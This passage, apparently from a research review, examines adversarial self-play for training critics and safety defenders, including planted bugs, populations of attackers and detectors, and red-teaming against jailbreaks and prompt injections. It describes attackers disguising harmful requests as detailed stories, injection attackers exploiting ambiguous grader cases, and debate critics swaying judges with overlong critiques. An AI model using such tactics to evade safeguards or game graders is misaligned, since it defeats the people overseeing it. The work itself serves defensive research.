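Accidental bugs might be a better source of practice than deliberate ones. In *BugPilot*, Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) asked a software agent either to plant a bug or to add a feature, and kept the new features that broke existing tests. They then took a 32-billion-parameter model already trained on other bugs and trained it on 1,200 more successful repairs. Its score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 49.9% to 51.9% when the repairs were of accidental bugs, but did not change when they were of deliberate ones. In a 14-billion-parameter model, however, the same kind of training on accidental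 bugs lowered the score from 41.1% to 40.4%, so the advantage is uncertain.

The same experiment shows why realism is hard to capture in one score. The accidental bugs had a mix of types closer to that of real bugs, but the changes that caused them averaged 4,376 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 394 for changes in SWE-bench Verified. Both embedding models that Choi and colleagues tried compare the text of the edits, so an injector could learn to imitate the wording of reference edits without reproducing the misunderstandings behind natural errors. Their finding that anchored bugs resemble the references more closely is weak evidence of realism, because the injector's reward depended on that resemblance.

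### Does anchoring tie a critic to known errors?

Developers may want a critic to catch errors that nobody has seen before. Rewarding the injector for errors that resemble known ones seems to work against that goal, because it makes the injector less likely to produce other kinds of errors.

The available results suggest that anchoring helps most with familiar errors. When the pool contained only bugs made by people, the average solve rate on the two sets of model errors was 11.4%, barely above the 10.7% for ordinary self-play. GPT-4o sorted the test bugs into types such as logic errors and misused library functions. On bugs that fit none of the named types, ordinary self-play scored 44% and anchored self-play 38%. This is the most direct sign that anchoring can reduce performance, but the paper doesn't report how many bugs were in that group.

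A test on outside programs supports the same conclusion. For *DebugBench*, Tian, Ye and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 plant bugs in solutions to programming puzzles. Repairers trained on BigCodeBench tasks fixed 58.7% of the Python bugs after self-play and 60.3% after anchored self-play. When Choi and colleagues trained and tested on separate parts of DebugBench, the scores were 58.7% and 66.3%. Anchoring therefore added 1.6 points on an unfamiliar source and 7.6 on a familiar one. Even as an unfamiliar source, DebugBench is a poor substitute for new natural errors, because GPT-4 planted the bugs from a list of types. More than half of the programs in the whole collection also combine two to four bugs.

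The detectors trained on real bugs in a second phase did find new examples of known kinds of errors in code they had never seen. He and colleagues ran them on 1,118 new repositories and inspected 100 warnings of each type. Half of the wrong-variable warnings were real bugs. Only 6 of the wrong-operator warnings were bugs, while 80 concerned code quality, mostly unconventional comparisons. The detector had learned to flag these because the real bugs in its training data included similar cases.

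None of these experiments tests the objection directly by removing one type of error from the reference pool and then measuring how well the model learns to handle it. Meanwhile, developers can leave part of the training unanchored. Yu and colleagues did this by showing their question writer between zero and five human-written examples at a time. With about 2,300 such examples, an 8-billion-parameter model's average score rose to 55.1%, from 53.7% with R-Zero. The solver also trained on the examples, so better questions may account for only part of the gain. Examples from one subject tended to help most in that subject, which again suggests that the reference material influences what the model learns.

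Developers can also update the pool with natural errors from a new model's failed attempts at programming tasks, which unit tests identify without human labeling. People would have to find new examples of errors that no automatic test can reliably detect, such as unsupported claims.

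## Keeping many opponents: populations and stored past versions

Anchored self-play mixes reference bugs into training so that a repairer keeps practising on realistic errors. A critic that trains only on the newest injector's errors can lose the ability to catch older ones, so developers can build a similar pool from the injector's earlier output. Some systems store past opponents, and others train a population of opponents at once. Experiments show a modest benefit from populations, but they don't show how much the stored versions contribute.

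### How a critic forgets

Training on one kind of error changes weights that the critic also uses for other kinds. Suppose a critic has learned to catch miscalculations, and the injector responds by inserting misread conditions instead. No training example now rewards the critic for catching bad arithmetic. An update that makes it flag fewer calculations does not lower its reward, and may even raise it by reducing false alarms on correct steps. The injector can later return to miscalculations and win again. Its win rate against the current critic would look normal throughout, even though neither model was making lasting progress.

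Researchers in evolutionary computing, which improves programs by copying the best ones with random changes, call this cycling. Cartlidge and Bullock, in *Caring versus Sharing* (2003), produced it with two populations of strings, where each string had 100 digits that were either zero or one. "Hosts" won by matching "parasites", and parasites won by avoiding a match. Depending on the parasite, a contest favored hosts with many ones or hosts with many zeros. Hosts gained ones while that helped them win, the parasites adapted by gaining zeros, and the hosts then switched to zeros.

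A pool of past opponents keeps older errors in training. To train a critic against past injectors, developers need to store only the injectors' errors and their labels, because a planted error doesn't react to the critic. To train an injector against past critics, they need to store the critics themselves, because those critics have to judge each new error.

The critic will already have mastered many of the stored errors, so most of them produce silent groups. If it starts to forget them and its detection rate falls from 99% to 90%, the share of mixed groups of eight rises from about 8% to 57%, and training pushes the rate back up. The pool therefore helps mainly when the critic starts to forget, although it uses up attempts throughout training.

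Rosin and Belew's hall of fame, introduced in the 1990s, is an early version of such a pool. Each new generation competes against both current opponents and the best members of earlier generations.

### Holding back opponents that win too often

Stored opponents solve only part of the problem, because the current opponents may win every contest. All the losers then have the same score, so selection cannot favor any of them, and both populations drift at random. This disengagement, as Cartlidge and Bullock call it, is the evolutionary counterpart of a silent group.

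Their remedy, reduced virulence, gives the most offspring to parasites that sometimes lose. Let x be a parasite's number of wins divided by the number that the best current parasite achieved. Its fitness is

f(x) = 2x/λ − x²/λ²,

which peaks at x = λ. The setting λ = 1 rewards winning as often as possible, while λ = 0.75 favors parasites that win three quarters as often as the best one.

| Score x | Fitness, λ = 1 | Fitness, λ = 0.75 | Fitness, λ = 0.5 |
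|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.94 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.89 | 0 |

Cartlidge and Bullock tested the rule on a simple game in which the string with more ones wins. To give parasites an advantage, they made 75% of parasite mutations produce a one, compared with 50% of host mutations. In a typical run with λ = 1, the populations disengaged twice, the second time for about 250 generations, and both lost much of their earlier progress. With λ = 0.75, they stayed engaged throughout and both reached higher scores. When parasites were held back too much, the populations tended to settle at a mediocre level. *Learning lessons from the common cold* (2002) reports results suggesting that reduced virulence also helps evolve sorting networks, which are fixed sequences of comparisons that put a list in order.

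The rule resembles the rewards that target a 25% or 50% success rate, but its target depends on what the injectors can currently achieve. If the best injector fools a strong critic only 20% of the time, λ = 0.75 favors a win rate of 15%, whereas no injector could reach a fixed target of 50%. The rule needs several injectors whose results differ. If every injector always wins, they all have x = 1 and the same fitness, so the rule can help prevent disengagement but cannot end it.

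### Choosing which past opponents to play

A growing pool soon holds more opponents than a model can play regularly. AlphaStar, the DeepMind system that reached grandmaster level in the strategy game StarCraft II in 2019, chose opponents based on how often the learner beat them. Its pool contained frozen copies of earlier players and "exploiters" trained to find weaknesses in the others.

Let x now be the learner's win rate against a stored opponent. One of AlphaStar's rules samples opponents in proportion to x(1 − x), and another in proportion to (1 − x)². The table applies both rules to three past opponents that the learner beats 10%, 50% and 90% of the time.

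| Learner's win rate x | Equal sampling | Weight x(1 − x) | Weight (1 − x)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 33% of games | 21% | 76% |
| 50% | 33% | 58% | 23% |
| 90% | 33% | 21% | 1% |
| **Average win rate** | 50% | 50% | 20% |
| **Average reward variance** | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.13 |

The x(1 − x) rule favors opponents of similar strength. Its weight equals the reward variance, so the learner plays most often against the opponents that give the strongest training signal. The (1 − x)² rule makes practice much harder and concentrates on the learner's worst weakness. In this example it gives slightly less signal per game than equal sampling, because most games end in a loss.

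Both rules give an old opponent more weight when the learner forgets how to beat it. If the learner's win rate against that opponent falls from 90% to 50%, the opponent's weight rises from 0.09 to 0.25 under the first rule and from 0.01 to 0.25 under the second. But the weight rises only when the estimated win rate is updated, and an opponent that appears in 1% of games supplies few results for updating it. Developers may therefore need to test the learner against that opponent separately.

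For a critic, x is the detection rate on a stored injector's errors. StarCraft's rules determine who lost, but a critic can also be scored as losing because the validity check mistook correct work for an error, or because the critic lacked the evidence to catch a real one. If an injector produced only such cases and the critic detected none of them, the injector would get the highest possible weight under (1 − x)² and zero weight under x(1 − x).

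### Four attackers and four detectors

Pahwa, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Peer Pressure*, trained a population of injectors against a population of critics for code security. Each injector starts with a code change that completes a development task in a real web application and passes the application's tests. It edits the change to add one weakness of an assigned, known type, such as a missing permission check. The weakness goes where developers have already confirmed that it can be exploited, so the injector does not search for unknown vulnerabilities.

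In 30% of the scenarios, the attacker must instead make an edit of similar size that adds no weakness, and it earns more if the detectors raise a false alarm. The detectors therefore practise on correct work written to look suspicious. Because attackers write both kinds of edit, a detector can't succeed just by recognizing code written by a model, a shortcut available to the critic of Juneja and colleagues.

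Running the code determines whether an edit is valid. The changed application must build, pass its tests and still complete the task. A program then tries to exploit the assigned weakness, and it must succeed if the attacker was told to add that weakness. If the edit should be harmless, every such program must fail.

Pahwa and colleagues compared running the code with static analysis, which inspects code without running it, on 600 changes. Static analysis flagged 35 of the 191 changes that could not be exploited and missed 19 of the 409 that could. The execution check can also miss weaknesses, because it covers only the chosen types. A hand check of 60 supposedly harmless edits found two that arguably weakened security in other ways.

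The attacker's reward is 0 for an edit that fails the check and 1 − q for one that passes, where q is the average confidence that four frozen detectors assign to the correct label. The reward is highest when the detectors are confidently wrong, so it does not favor an intermediate detection rate.

The two populations have four members each. All eight members share one frozen copy of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, and each adds its own trainable weights, about 0.1% of the model's size. Every 50 rounds, the system removes the weakest member of each population, judged by its results and by how much its behavior differs from the others'. It replaces that member with a randomly altered copy of a stronger one or a blend of two. Training lasts 1,000 rounds, and developers would deploy only one of the detectors.

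### Comparing attackers with each other

The populations also change how each model learns from its reward. Pahwa and colleagues compare single attempts by two different attackers, whereas group-relative training compares several attempts by one model. Both attackers receive the same scenario and face the same four detectors. In the worked example, the detectors' average confidence in the correct label is 0.68 for one attacker's change and 0.32 for the other's, so the attackers' rewards are 0.32 and 0.68 respectively. Each attacker's advantage is its own reward minus the other's, which gives −0.36 and +0.36. Pairs of detectors learn in the same way from reviewing the same change.

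Comparing two attackers in the same scenario removes the effect of differences in difficulty between scenarios. If rewards have variance σ² and the two attackers' rewards have correlation ρ, the difference between them has variance 2σ²(1 − ρ). Pahwa and colleagues measured ρ = 0.60, which predicts a variance of 0.80σ². The measured value was 0.77σ².

Lower variance does not always produce a better detector. Without replacement of weak members and rewards for variety, ρ rose to 0.86 and the predicted variance dropped to 0.28σ², but the final detector got worse. The attackers had become so alike that comparing them revealed little about which choices worked.

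### What the population added

The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of weaknesses caught and the share of harmless changes accepted. Random guessing scores 50%. The familiar application is the one used in training, but the test scenarios are new. The unfamiliar score is an average over four other applications.

| Training | Familiar application | Unfamiliar applications |
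|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 55.9% |
| Fixed security data | 74.0% | 59.3% |
| One attacker and one detector | 81.0% | 61.4% |
| Populations, ordinary baseline | 85.4% | 62.5% |
| Populations, matched comparison | 87.0% | 64.8% |

On unfamiliar applications, the full method beat the single pair by 3.4 points and training on fixed data by 5.5. Both margins are well supported, since the main comparisons use 12 to 24 training runs with different random seeds and the paired differences have standard errors of 0.4 to 0.6 points. But the other models start from the fixed-data model, so the 5.5 points measure the benefit of adding the game and don't show whether the game beats an equal amount of extra training on fixed data.

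Of that gain, 2.1 points came from playing the game with a single pair, 1.1 from using populations, and 2.3 from comparing models in matched scenarios. Most of the population's advantage over the single pair therefore came from better credit assignment, which a population makes possible, rather than from the variety of opponents.

Comparing two attempts by the same attacker, as group-relative training would, gave 62.4% with the same number of changes and 64.4% with twice as many. The second result was statistically indistinguishable from that of the full method. Two attempts by one attacker cover one scenario, while the matched comparison splits the two attempts between two attackers, so each attacker covers twice as many different scenarios with the same number of attempts. This suggests that variety in the scenarios matters, although the 64.4% run also used twice as many changes.

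Variety among the attackers needs active support. When weak members were not replaced and attackers got no bonus for being different, accuracy on unfamiliar applications fell from 64.8% to 63.6%. Five of 12 runs collapsed, for example into always giving the same verdict or using a single form of attack, compared with one of 12 for the full method. How replacements were created mattered little, as copying a strong member still gave 64.5%.

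### Progress during training

Pahwa and colleagues report training curves, averaged over three runs, instead of scores for a few long rounds. The share of attempts in which attackers slipped a working weakness past the original detectors rose from 19% to 37%. The detectors' balanced accuracy against the original attackers rose from 62% to 89%. But the attackers' success against the current detectors stayed near 14%, with no clear trend.

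Cross-play between stored versions shows the same progress and little sign of forgetting:

| Weaknesses that evade detection | Early attackers | Late attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Early detectors | about 14% | 38% |
| Late detectors | 5% | about 14% |

The final detector also caught 94.2% of the changes that had evaded earlier versions. In a separate experiment, the same method trained guard models that screen harmful requests to a chatbot. The final guard let through 5.1% of attacks from the version of the attacker a quarter of the way through training, 6.4% from the halfway version and 9.3% from the final version. A guard that had forgotten older tactics would have done worse against the older attackers.

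These results can't show that stored opponents prevented forgetting. The training procedure can draw its panels of opposing models from an archive of earlier versions as well as from the current population, but Pahwa and colleagues report no run without the archive. The variety of current attackers could also have prevented forgetting by keeping older tactics in use, as could the penalty for moving far from the base model, which limits how much training can overwrite earlier skills.

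The detector's gains on unfamiliar applications shrank more slowly than those in earlier experiments with two or three rounds. Its score rose from 59.3% to about 62.4% with half the budget of attacker-written changes, and to 64.8% with all of it. The first half added about 3.1 points and the second about 2.4.

### The drop on unfamiliar applications

Accuracy fell from 87.0% on the familiar application to 64.8% on unfamiliar ones, and less than half of the 13-point gain over fixed data carried over. Pahwa and colleagues also tested the detector on held-out files from the training application, where accuracy was still 85.4%, so memorizing particular files doesn't explain the drop. The unfamiliar applications use different programming languages and frameworks, so the detector probably learned patterns specific to its training application.

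Even Claude Opus 4.8, a much larger model, scored only 58.9% on the unfamiliar applications without special training. But part of the detector's score could come from superficial clues, since a simple classifier that counted features such as added or removed conditions reached 57.9% without analyzing security. When Pahwa and colleagues gave credit only for judging both the harmful and the harmless change in a pair correctly, the classifier scored 11.8% and the detector 41.0%.

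More varied source material helped about as much as a population did. Adding six applications and five types of weakness to the training set raised accuracy on unfamiliar applications from 64.8% to 67.6%. Most of the gain came from better detection of missing permission checks, where accuracy rose from 61.7% to 69.0%. These are hard to learn from one application because the flaw is the absence of code. Four attackers can find more ways to hide a weakness, but they are limited to the types that the developers have chosen and built a check for.

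The test weaknesses in all these applications are planted. To study natural errors, Pahwa and colleagues trained a separate 9-billion-parameter model to search whole code repositories and tested it on 172 published vulnerabilities. The model had to report where each vulnerability began, where it did harm and the path between them.

| Training | Vulnerabilities found, of 172 |
|---|---|
| None | 7 |
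| Fixed security data | 10 |
| One attacker and one detector | 14 |
| Populations, ordinary baseline | 16 |
| Populations, matched comparison | 18 |
| The same, with six more applications | 23 |

The order matches the results on planted weaknesses, which is some evidence that the training helps with natural errors. But the single pair and the populations differ by only two to four vulnerabilities, and even the best version missed 149.

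False alarms would also limit its use. With a threshold that flags 10% of harmless changes, the smaller detector caught 53.0% of the weaknesses in unfamiliar applications, up from 42.4% with fixed data. If 5% of changes contained a weakness, only about 22% of its alarms would be correct.

### Training on stored adversaries from easiest to hardest

A pool of past opponents can also provide a curriculum after the opponents have stopped learning. *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) tested this with detectors of state-run influence campaigns on Twitter. The adversaries are simulated accounts rather than planted errors, and the detector reads an account's posts one by one until it flags the account or lets it pass.

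Tian and Rizoiu first ran ten games. The adversaries differed in their starting behavior and in whether their goal was to avoid detection, attract engagement or both. In one game, the adversary imitated real campaign accounts and never changed. In the other nine, an adversary and a detector trained together, and each game mixed in randomly chosen past opponents so that neither side would forget old strategies.

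They then played all ten final adversaries against all ten final detectors and ranked each adversary by its average miss rate, the share of its accounts that the detectors let pass. A new detector trained on these frozen adversaries, starting with the easiest. The system added the next adversary when the detector's misses and false alarms were low enough or a time limit expired, and it kept the earlier ones in the pool.

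The system samples opponents already added in proportion to e^(λm), where m is the detector's current miss rate and λ controls how strongly sampling favors hard opponents. With λ = 2, opponents the detector misses 90%, 50% and 10% of the time would receive about 61%, 27% and 12% of the practice. This favors hard opponents less than AlphaStar's (1 − x)² rule does and leaves more practice against those the detector has nearly mastered.

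The scores below are F1 averaged over campaign and ordinary accounts, from five training runs. The first two columns use real accounts from countries or groups absent from training, and the last uses the simulated adversaries. "Live co-evolution" is the best of three detectors on unseen campaigns.

| Detector's training | Unseen groups | Unseen groups, later period | Adaptive adversaries missed |
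|---|---|---|---|
| Archived campaigns only | 0.62 | 0.50 | 43% |
| Live co-evolution | 0.67 | 0.60 | 29% |
| Stored adversaries, hardest first | 0.67 | 0.61 | not reported |
| Stored adversaries, random order | 0.74 | 0.68 | 22% |
| Stored adversaries, easiest first | 0.81 | 0.74 | 15% |

Training on the adversaries from easiest to hardest beat live co-evolution by 0.14 on unseen groups. The order accounts for about half of that margin, since training on the same adversaries in random order gave 0.74. The difference between the two orders is nearly four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Starting with the hardest adversaries removed the advantage, even though the detector still trained on the whole collection.

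The comparison with live co-evolution is less fair. Each live detector faced adversaries from only one game, while the ranked curriculum drew on all ten, and Tian and Rizoiu don't say whether the detectors received equal amounts of training. A fairer test would train one detector against all the adversaries while they were still learning. The result does show that the stored adversaries' behavior is worth reusing, but those adversaries came mostly from live games, so developers may still need co-evolution.

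Further attacks showed that a detector trained in a single game can do much worse against adversaries that start from different behavior. Tian and Rizoiu froze the detectors and trained new adversaries against each one. The live detector in the table missed 31% of the new adversaries that began with the same behavior as its training opponent, but 64% of those that began by imitating real campaigns. The detector trained from easiest to hardest missed between 18% and 23%, whatever the starting behavior. The detector trained in random order missed between 26% and 37%.

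### Separating the pool from everything around it

None of these experiments compares the same system with and without its stored past versions. Juneja and colleagues mixed old and current errors throughout training, and Chen and colleagues used an older critic and reused data in their second round, but neither study measured the effect separately. Pahwa and colleagues isolate the benefit of having several current models. Tian and Rizoiu isolate the effect of the order in which a detector faces a fixed collection of opponents, but they never remove the random replay within each game. In the closest test of stored errors alone, Wei and colleagues found that a repairer trained only on stored bugs did worse than one in full self-play, though it also no longer practiced planting bugs.

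A direct test would train two critics from the same starting point, with the same total number of errors and the same sequence of injectors. One critic would see only new errors, while the other would get a quarter of its errors from earlier rounds. Developers would then test both on errors from the oldest injector, errors from the newest injector and natural errors, with correct work included in each test. If each critic instead trained against its own injector, the one that retained old errors would push its injector in a different direction, and the two would no longer face the same curriculum. The critic trained on old errors would also see a quarter fewer new ones, so it could retain more and still learn more slowly.

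## Experiments that freeze one side: does an improving opponent beat a fixed one?

Developers can test whether the injector needs to improve at all by training one critic against an injector that learns and another against one that stays fixed. Some of the most direct comparisons come from two related games, neither of which plants errors in correct work. In training against adversarial prompts, an attacker tries to make a defender misbehave and the defender tries to respond properly, so the attacker resembles an injector and the defender a critic. In debate, one model proposes a solution and another argues against it in front of a judge. The debate experiments test the reverse question of whether a better critic leads to better solutions.

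### What counts as a fixed opponent

These experiments freeze one side during training while the other learns. If a defender trained against a learning attacker does better on outside tests than one trained against a fixed attacker, the attacker's learning may be the cause.

Whether the opponent's weights are updated is rarely the only difference between an improving opponent and a fixed one, because "fixed" can mean several things. A fixed opponent may be a stock of old material, or a frozen model that writes something new for each task. A frozen model may also try its material on the current learner before submitting it, and so react to the learner's progress although its weights don't change.

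### Self-RedTeam: near-perfect on familiar prompts

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes Self-RedTeam, in which one model plays both attacker and defender. The attacker receives a harmful or harmless request and disguises it by rewriting it. The attacker wins if the defender gives a harmful answer or refuses a harmless request. The harmless requests serve the same purpose as correct work in a critic's training, because a defender that refuses everything loses on them. The attacker also earns a reward for keeping harmful requests harmful and harmless ones harmless, which loosely corresponds to the validity check.

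For comparison, Liu and colleagues trained a defender alone on a fixed set of requests. It soon looked nearly perfect in training and refused more reliably than the self-play defender. The table shows how versions of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct did on outside tests. "Imitation" means extra training on ordinary conversations. Without it, both methods made the model much worse at following everyday instructions.

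| Training | Disguised harmful requests that succeed, WildJailbreak | The same, HarmBench | Plain harmful requests that succeed, HarmBench | Harmless lookalikes answered, WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2% | 13.1% | 5.6% | 99.2% |
| Fixed requests | 51.4% | 8.3% | 0.5% | 98.3% |
| Self-play | 27.2% | 4.6% | 0.5% | 95.5% |
| Fixed requests and imitation | 50.5% | 8.4% | 1.1% | 98.8% |
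| Self-play and imitation | 37.2% | 6.4% | 1.0% | 96.9% |

The two methods tied on plain harmful requests, which resemble the fixed training set. Self-play did better on disguised requests, but not on every test. For example, the two versions with imitation scored 10.4% and 10.6% on DAN, a collection of jailbreak prompts. The largest gains were on WildJailbreak, which also supplied the training requests.

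Part of the gain came from the defender refusing more often. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and no imitation, self-play cut the success rate of WildJailbreak's disguised harmful requests from 34.5% to 14.0%, but the defender also answered fewer of the harmless lookalikes, down from 95.2% to 85.2%. The average of the two rates, harmful requests resisted and harmless ones answered, still rose from about 80% to 86%, so the defender also got better at telling them apart.

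A more serious weakness of the comparison is that the "fixed attacker" was a set of undisguised requests, while half of the self-play defender's requests were disguised. Self-play also used 50% more training samples. The experiment therefore shows that practice on disguised requests helps a defender handle them. A frozen attacker that rewrote the same requests might have helped just as much, but Liu and colleagues do not report testing one.

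Their attacker-only experiment is cleaner, because a real model stays frozen on the other side. The attacker kept winning, but only about 60% of its rewrites preserved the original request's type, harmful or harmless. Half of the requests were harmless, so an attacker that ignored the original and always wrote a harmful request would match the type 50% of the time. The attacker also settled on a single tactic, wrapping the request in a detailed story, which it used in 86.3% of 248 sampled attacks. In self-play, the most common tactic made up 29.8%.

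Liu and colleagues measure this variety with the entropy of the tactics, H, which is higher when attacks are spread more evenly across tactics. The effective number of tactics, 2^H, is 1.9 for the attacker trained alone and 4.6 in self-play. A frozen defender never fixes the weakness the attacker has found, so the attacker gains little by finding another. The same would be true of an injector trained for long against a frozen critic, and if the injector's validity check were weak, it could drift toward edits that aren't errors.

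The paper also proves that a defender at equilibrium gives a safe response to every prompt. The proof relies on refusal always being safe. A critic has no equivalent option, because flagging everything is wrong whenever the work is correct, so the guarantee does not carry over to critics.

### GPT-Red: attackers that keep getting better

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the comparison that Self-RedTeam lacks. GPT-Red is an OpenAI model trained to find prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material a model reads while working, such as a web page or an email. It can test an attack on the defender and revise it before submitting it. Automatic checks reject attacks that break the rules, for example by changing text that a real attacker could not reach.

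In smaller experiments on handling conflicting instructions, Wallace and colleagues trained defenders against three kinds of attacker. Two were frozen, prompted models, one of which could test its attacks on the defender first. The third learned through self-play. Defenders trained against the learning attacker improved fastest and ended up the most robust on held-out tests. This is good evidence for an improving opponent, because the frozen attackers also wrote new attacks, and one could adapt them to the current defender. But the learning attacker also became stronger than the frozen ones, so the result doesn't show whether the defender needed an opponent that improved gradually or just a strong one.

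When stored versions were played against each other, later attackers nearly always did better than earlier ones against every stored defender, so training against the newest defender also improved them against the others. Wallace and colleagues also trained attackers against a frozen defender. These attackers did well against that defender but worse against others, and they more often collapsed into a few tactics, as in Self-RedTeam.

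Steady attacker progress alone doesn't show whether the defender is improving. Suppose training raises the attacker's success rate against the first defender from 40% to 70%. If its success rate against the last defender rises from 10% to 30%, the defender has improved a great deal, but if that rate also rises from 40% to 70%, the defender has learned nothing. Later attackers are better against every defender in both cases. Testing the defenders against a frozen attacker would distinguish these cases. The rising scores on held-out tests suggest that OpenAI's defenders did improve. The attackers' progress against the latest defender means that it still has weaknesses to learn from, but also that it may fail against the next attacker.

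Some of an attacker's wins may also be spurious. Wallace and colleagues describe attackers that commonly exploited ambiguous cases, in which a reasonable response technically breaks a rule and an automatic grader records a failure. An error injector gets a similar spurious win when a validity check mistakes a correct step for an error, so someone has to read a sample of the wins at each stage.

The attacks were diverse partly because there were several defenders. With only one, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks, even though that defender was learning too. Wallace and colleagues also trained an attacker against nine frozen defenders and replayed each successful attack on the eight defenders it had not been used against. Many of the attacks failed on the other defenders, which shows that the attacker had tailored them to particular models. All nine defenders were frozen,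 so varied opponents can encourage different tactics even when none of them improves.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), an announcement of the same work, GPT-Red finished training before it generated attacks for the production model, GPT-5.6. In one test, GPT-5.6 trained on the weaker half of a set of attacks and OpenAI tested it on the stronger half. Its robustness rose above 50% there and on the other held-out sets, reaching 89% on the best of them. It also resisted every attack in a human-written collection, after a correction for one grading mistake. OpenAI did not train a matching model without GPT-Red, so the attacker's share of these gains is unknown.

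The finished GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, which arrive in chat messages. At that rate, only about 0.4% of groups of eight attempts would contain both successes and failures. A defender can evidently learn a lot from a strong fixed attacker, but GPT-5.6 Sol has almost nothing left to learn from GPT-Red about direct injections. Further progress would need a new attacker, and OpenAI plans to train stronger ones.

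### Debate: a better critic that made no clear difference

*Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (Arcadia Alignment, 2026) reports a null result from experiments that changed no model weights. A proposer wrote 50 solutions to each question, and a critic wrote 50 critiques of each solution. A weaker judge then estimated the probability that the solution was correct. Best-of-n selection optimized the proposer by drawing n solutions at random and keeping the one the judge rated highest. It optimized the critic by drawing m critiques at random and keeping the one that lowered the judge's rating most.

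An item ranked r-th from the bottom in a pool of N wins a best-of-n draw with probability

(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ.

With 50 critiques and m = 10, the most damaging critique is selected 18% of the time, compared with 2% for a random draw. One of the ten most damaging is selected 89% of the time. This changes the critic's behavior, but only by selecting among critiques that the original critic already writes.

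The main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as both proposer and critic and Qwen3.6-35B as the judge. Other experiments used GPT-5.4-mini and GLM-5.2 as debaters, and DeepSeek-v4-Flash and Gemma4-12B as judges. The 28 questions came from LiveCodeBench (programming), miniF2F (formal proofs in the language Lean) and ARC-AGI-1 (grid puzzles). Arcadia Alignment chose questions that Sonnet solved between 5% and 60% of the time, to leave room for improvement.

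Without a critic, selecting the solutions that the judge rated highest lowered accuracy on LiveCodeBench, because the judge rated some convincing wrong answers too highly. Adding an ordinary critic removed that effect. But replacing the ordinary critic with a best-of-10 critic barely changed accuracy in any of the three domains, or on 30 questions chosen more randomly. When the proposer could reply to the critique, optimizing the critic seemed to help slightly on LiveCodeBench, but the 95% intervals were too wide to tell whether the gain was real.

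The effect varied by question. On five of the ten LiveCodeBench questions, optimizing the critic helped, typically because the selected critiques included a numerical counterexample to the solution. On another, it hurt, and even the best critiques found no working counterexample. One of the printed successes also shows how loosely the judge checked, because its verdict was right but the winning critique's counterexample was miscalculated. In a simple case of this random-walk task, the walker starts at the middle of three points and must visit both ends. The proposed formula gives an average of 6 steps. The critique gives the correct answer as 4, and the judge then gave the solution no chance of being right. The correct answer is 5, because the walker takes one step to the first end, one step back, and three more on average to reach the other end.

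According to a follow-up comment on the study, averaging the judge's ratings over many ordinary critiques improved accuracy substantially, while picking the most damaging critique added little, except on LiveCodeBench with replies. More output from a fixed critic can therefore help just by making the judge's rating less noisy.

Arcadia Alignment lists several limits and doesn't conclude that critic optimization is useless. The experiment used few questions, debaters without hidden reasoning, and a judge that answers in a single word, and it didn't test other prompts. Selection also can't reproduce what reinforcement learning can learn across questions, such as one trick that fools the judge on all of them.

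### Why the results differ

An improving opponent can help only if the fixed one leaves room for improvement. The undisguised requests in Self-RedTeam left a lot of room. Sonnet's ordinary critiques left less, because they already corrected much of the judge's weakness, and with replies, accuracy was close to its ceiling on two of the three domains. The critic also has to know something that the judge doesn't. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that debate on code and logic tasks helped only when the critic was better at recognizing correct answers than the judge was alone.

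The amount of optimization also matters. A fixed critic may be good enough when the proposer only picks among 10 or 20 solutions, but become exploitable over a long training run. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a single model as both proposer and critic on mathematics problems, with a weaker frozen judge. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic, and stayed high for longer. In preliminary runs, frozen critics gave no better results than having no critic, and the researchers concluded that training the critic was essential. They give few details of those runs, so this is weaker evidence than their main result.

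Even in the successful runs, cross-play between neighboring versions suggested that the critic stopped improving after about a quarter of training and the proposer after about 40%. Leaving the critic without a word limit also caused harm, because it then won almost every debate by writing long critiques that swayed the judge.

A critic trained on planted errors avoids that problem because its reward comes from a stored label rather than from persuading a judge. Kenton and colleagues found that their critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well when they rewarded it for matching the true answer, but progressed slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the truth.

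The third difference is how closely the test resembles the fixed opponent's material. The same two models tied on plain requests, but Self-RedTeam's had a large lead on disguised ones. If natural errors look like those of an untrained injector, a fixed injector may prepare a critic well enough, while a trained one may drift away from such errors, as the injector of Choi and colleagues probably did. The case for an improving injector is stronger if the critic will face deliberate sabotage.

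### A matching experiment with an error injector

Comparing only a fixed stock of errors with full co-training would repeat Self-RedTeam's problem. Five critics, all starting from the same model, would separate the possible causes:

| Source of the critic's planted errors | What it adds to the comparison |
|---|---|
| A fixed stock | The baseline |
| A frozen injector that keeps writing new errors | Fresh material |
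| The same injector, keeping only errors that the current critic sometimes catches | Difficulty matched to the critic |
| An injector trained against the current critic | Learning by the injector |
| The final version of that trained injector, now frozen, with a new critic | A strong opponent that doesn't improve |

The third critic is an important control because filtering a frozen injector's errors by detection rate already produces a curriculum, as long as the injector sometimes writes errors hard enough for the improving critic. The fifth critic's training resembles how OpenAI trained GPT-5.6. If the fifth critic matched the fourth, the critic would need a strong injector but not a gradually improving one, and developers could train an injector once and reuse it for several critics.

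All five critics would need the same number of training attempts, the same validity check and the same proportion of correct work. The computation used to train the injector should count as well, since developers could use it to generate more errors with a frozen one. People would have to check a sample of labels for each critic separately, because only training rewards an injector for exploiting the validity check.

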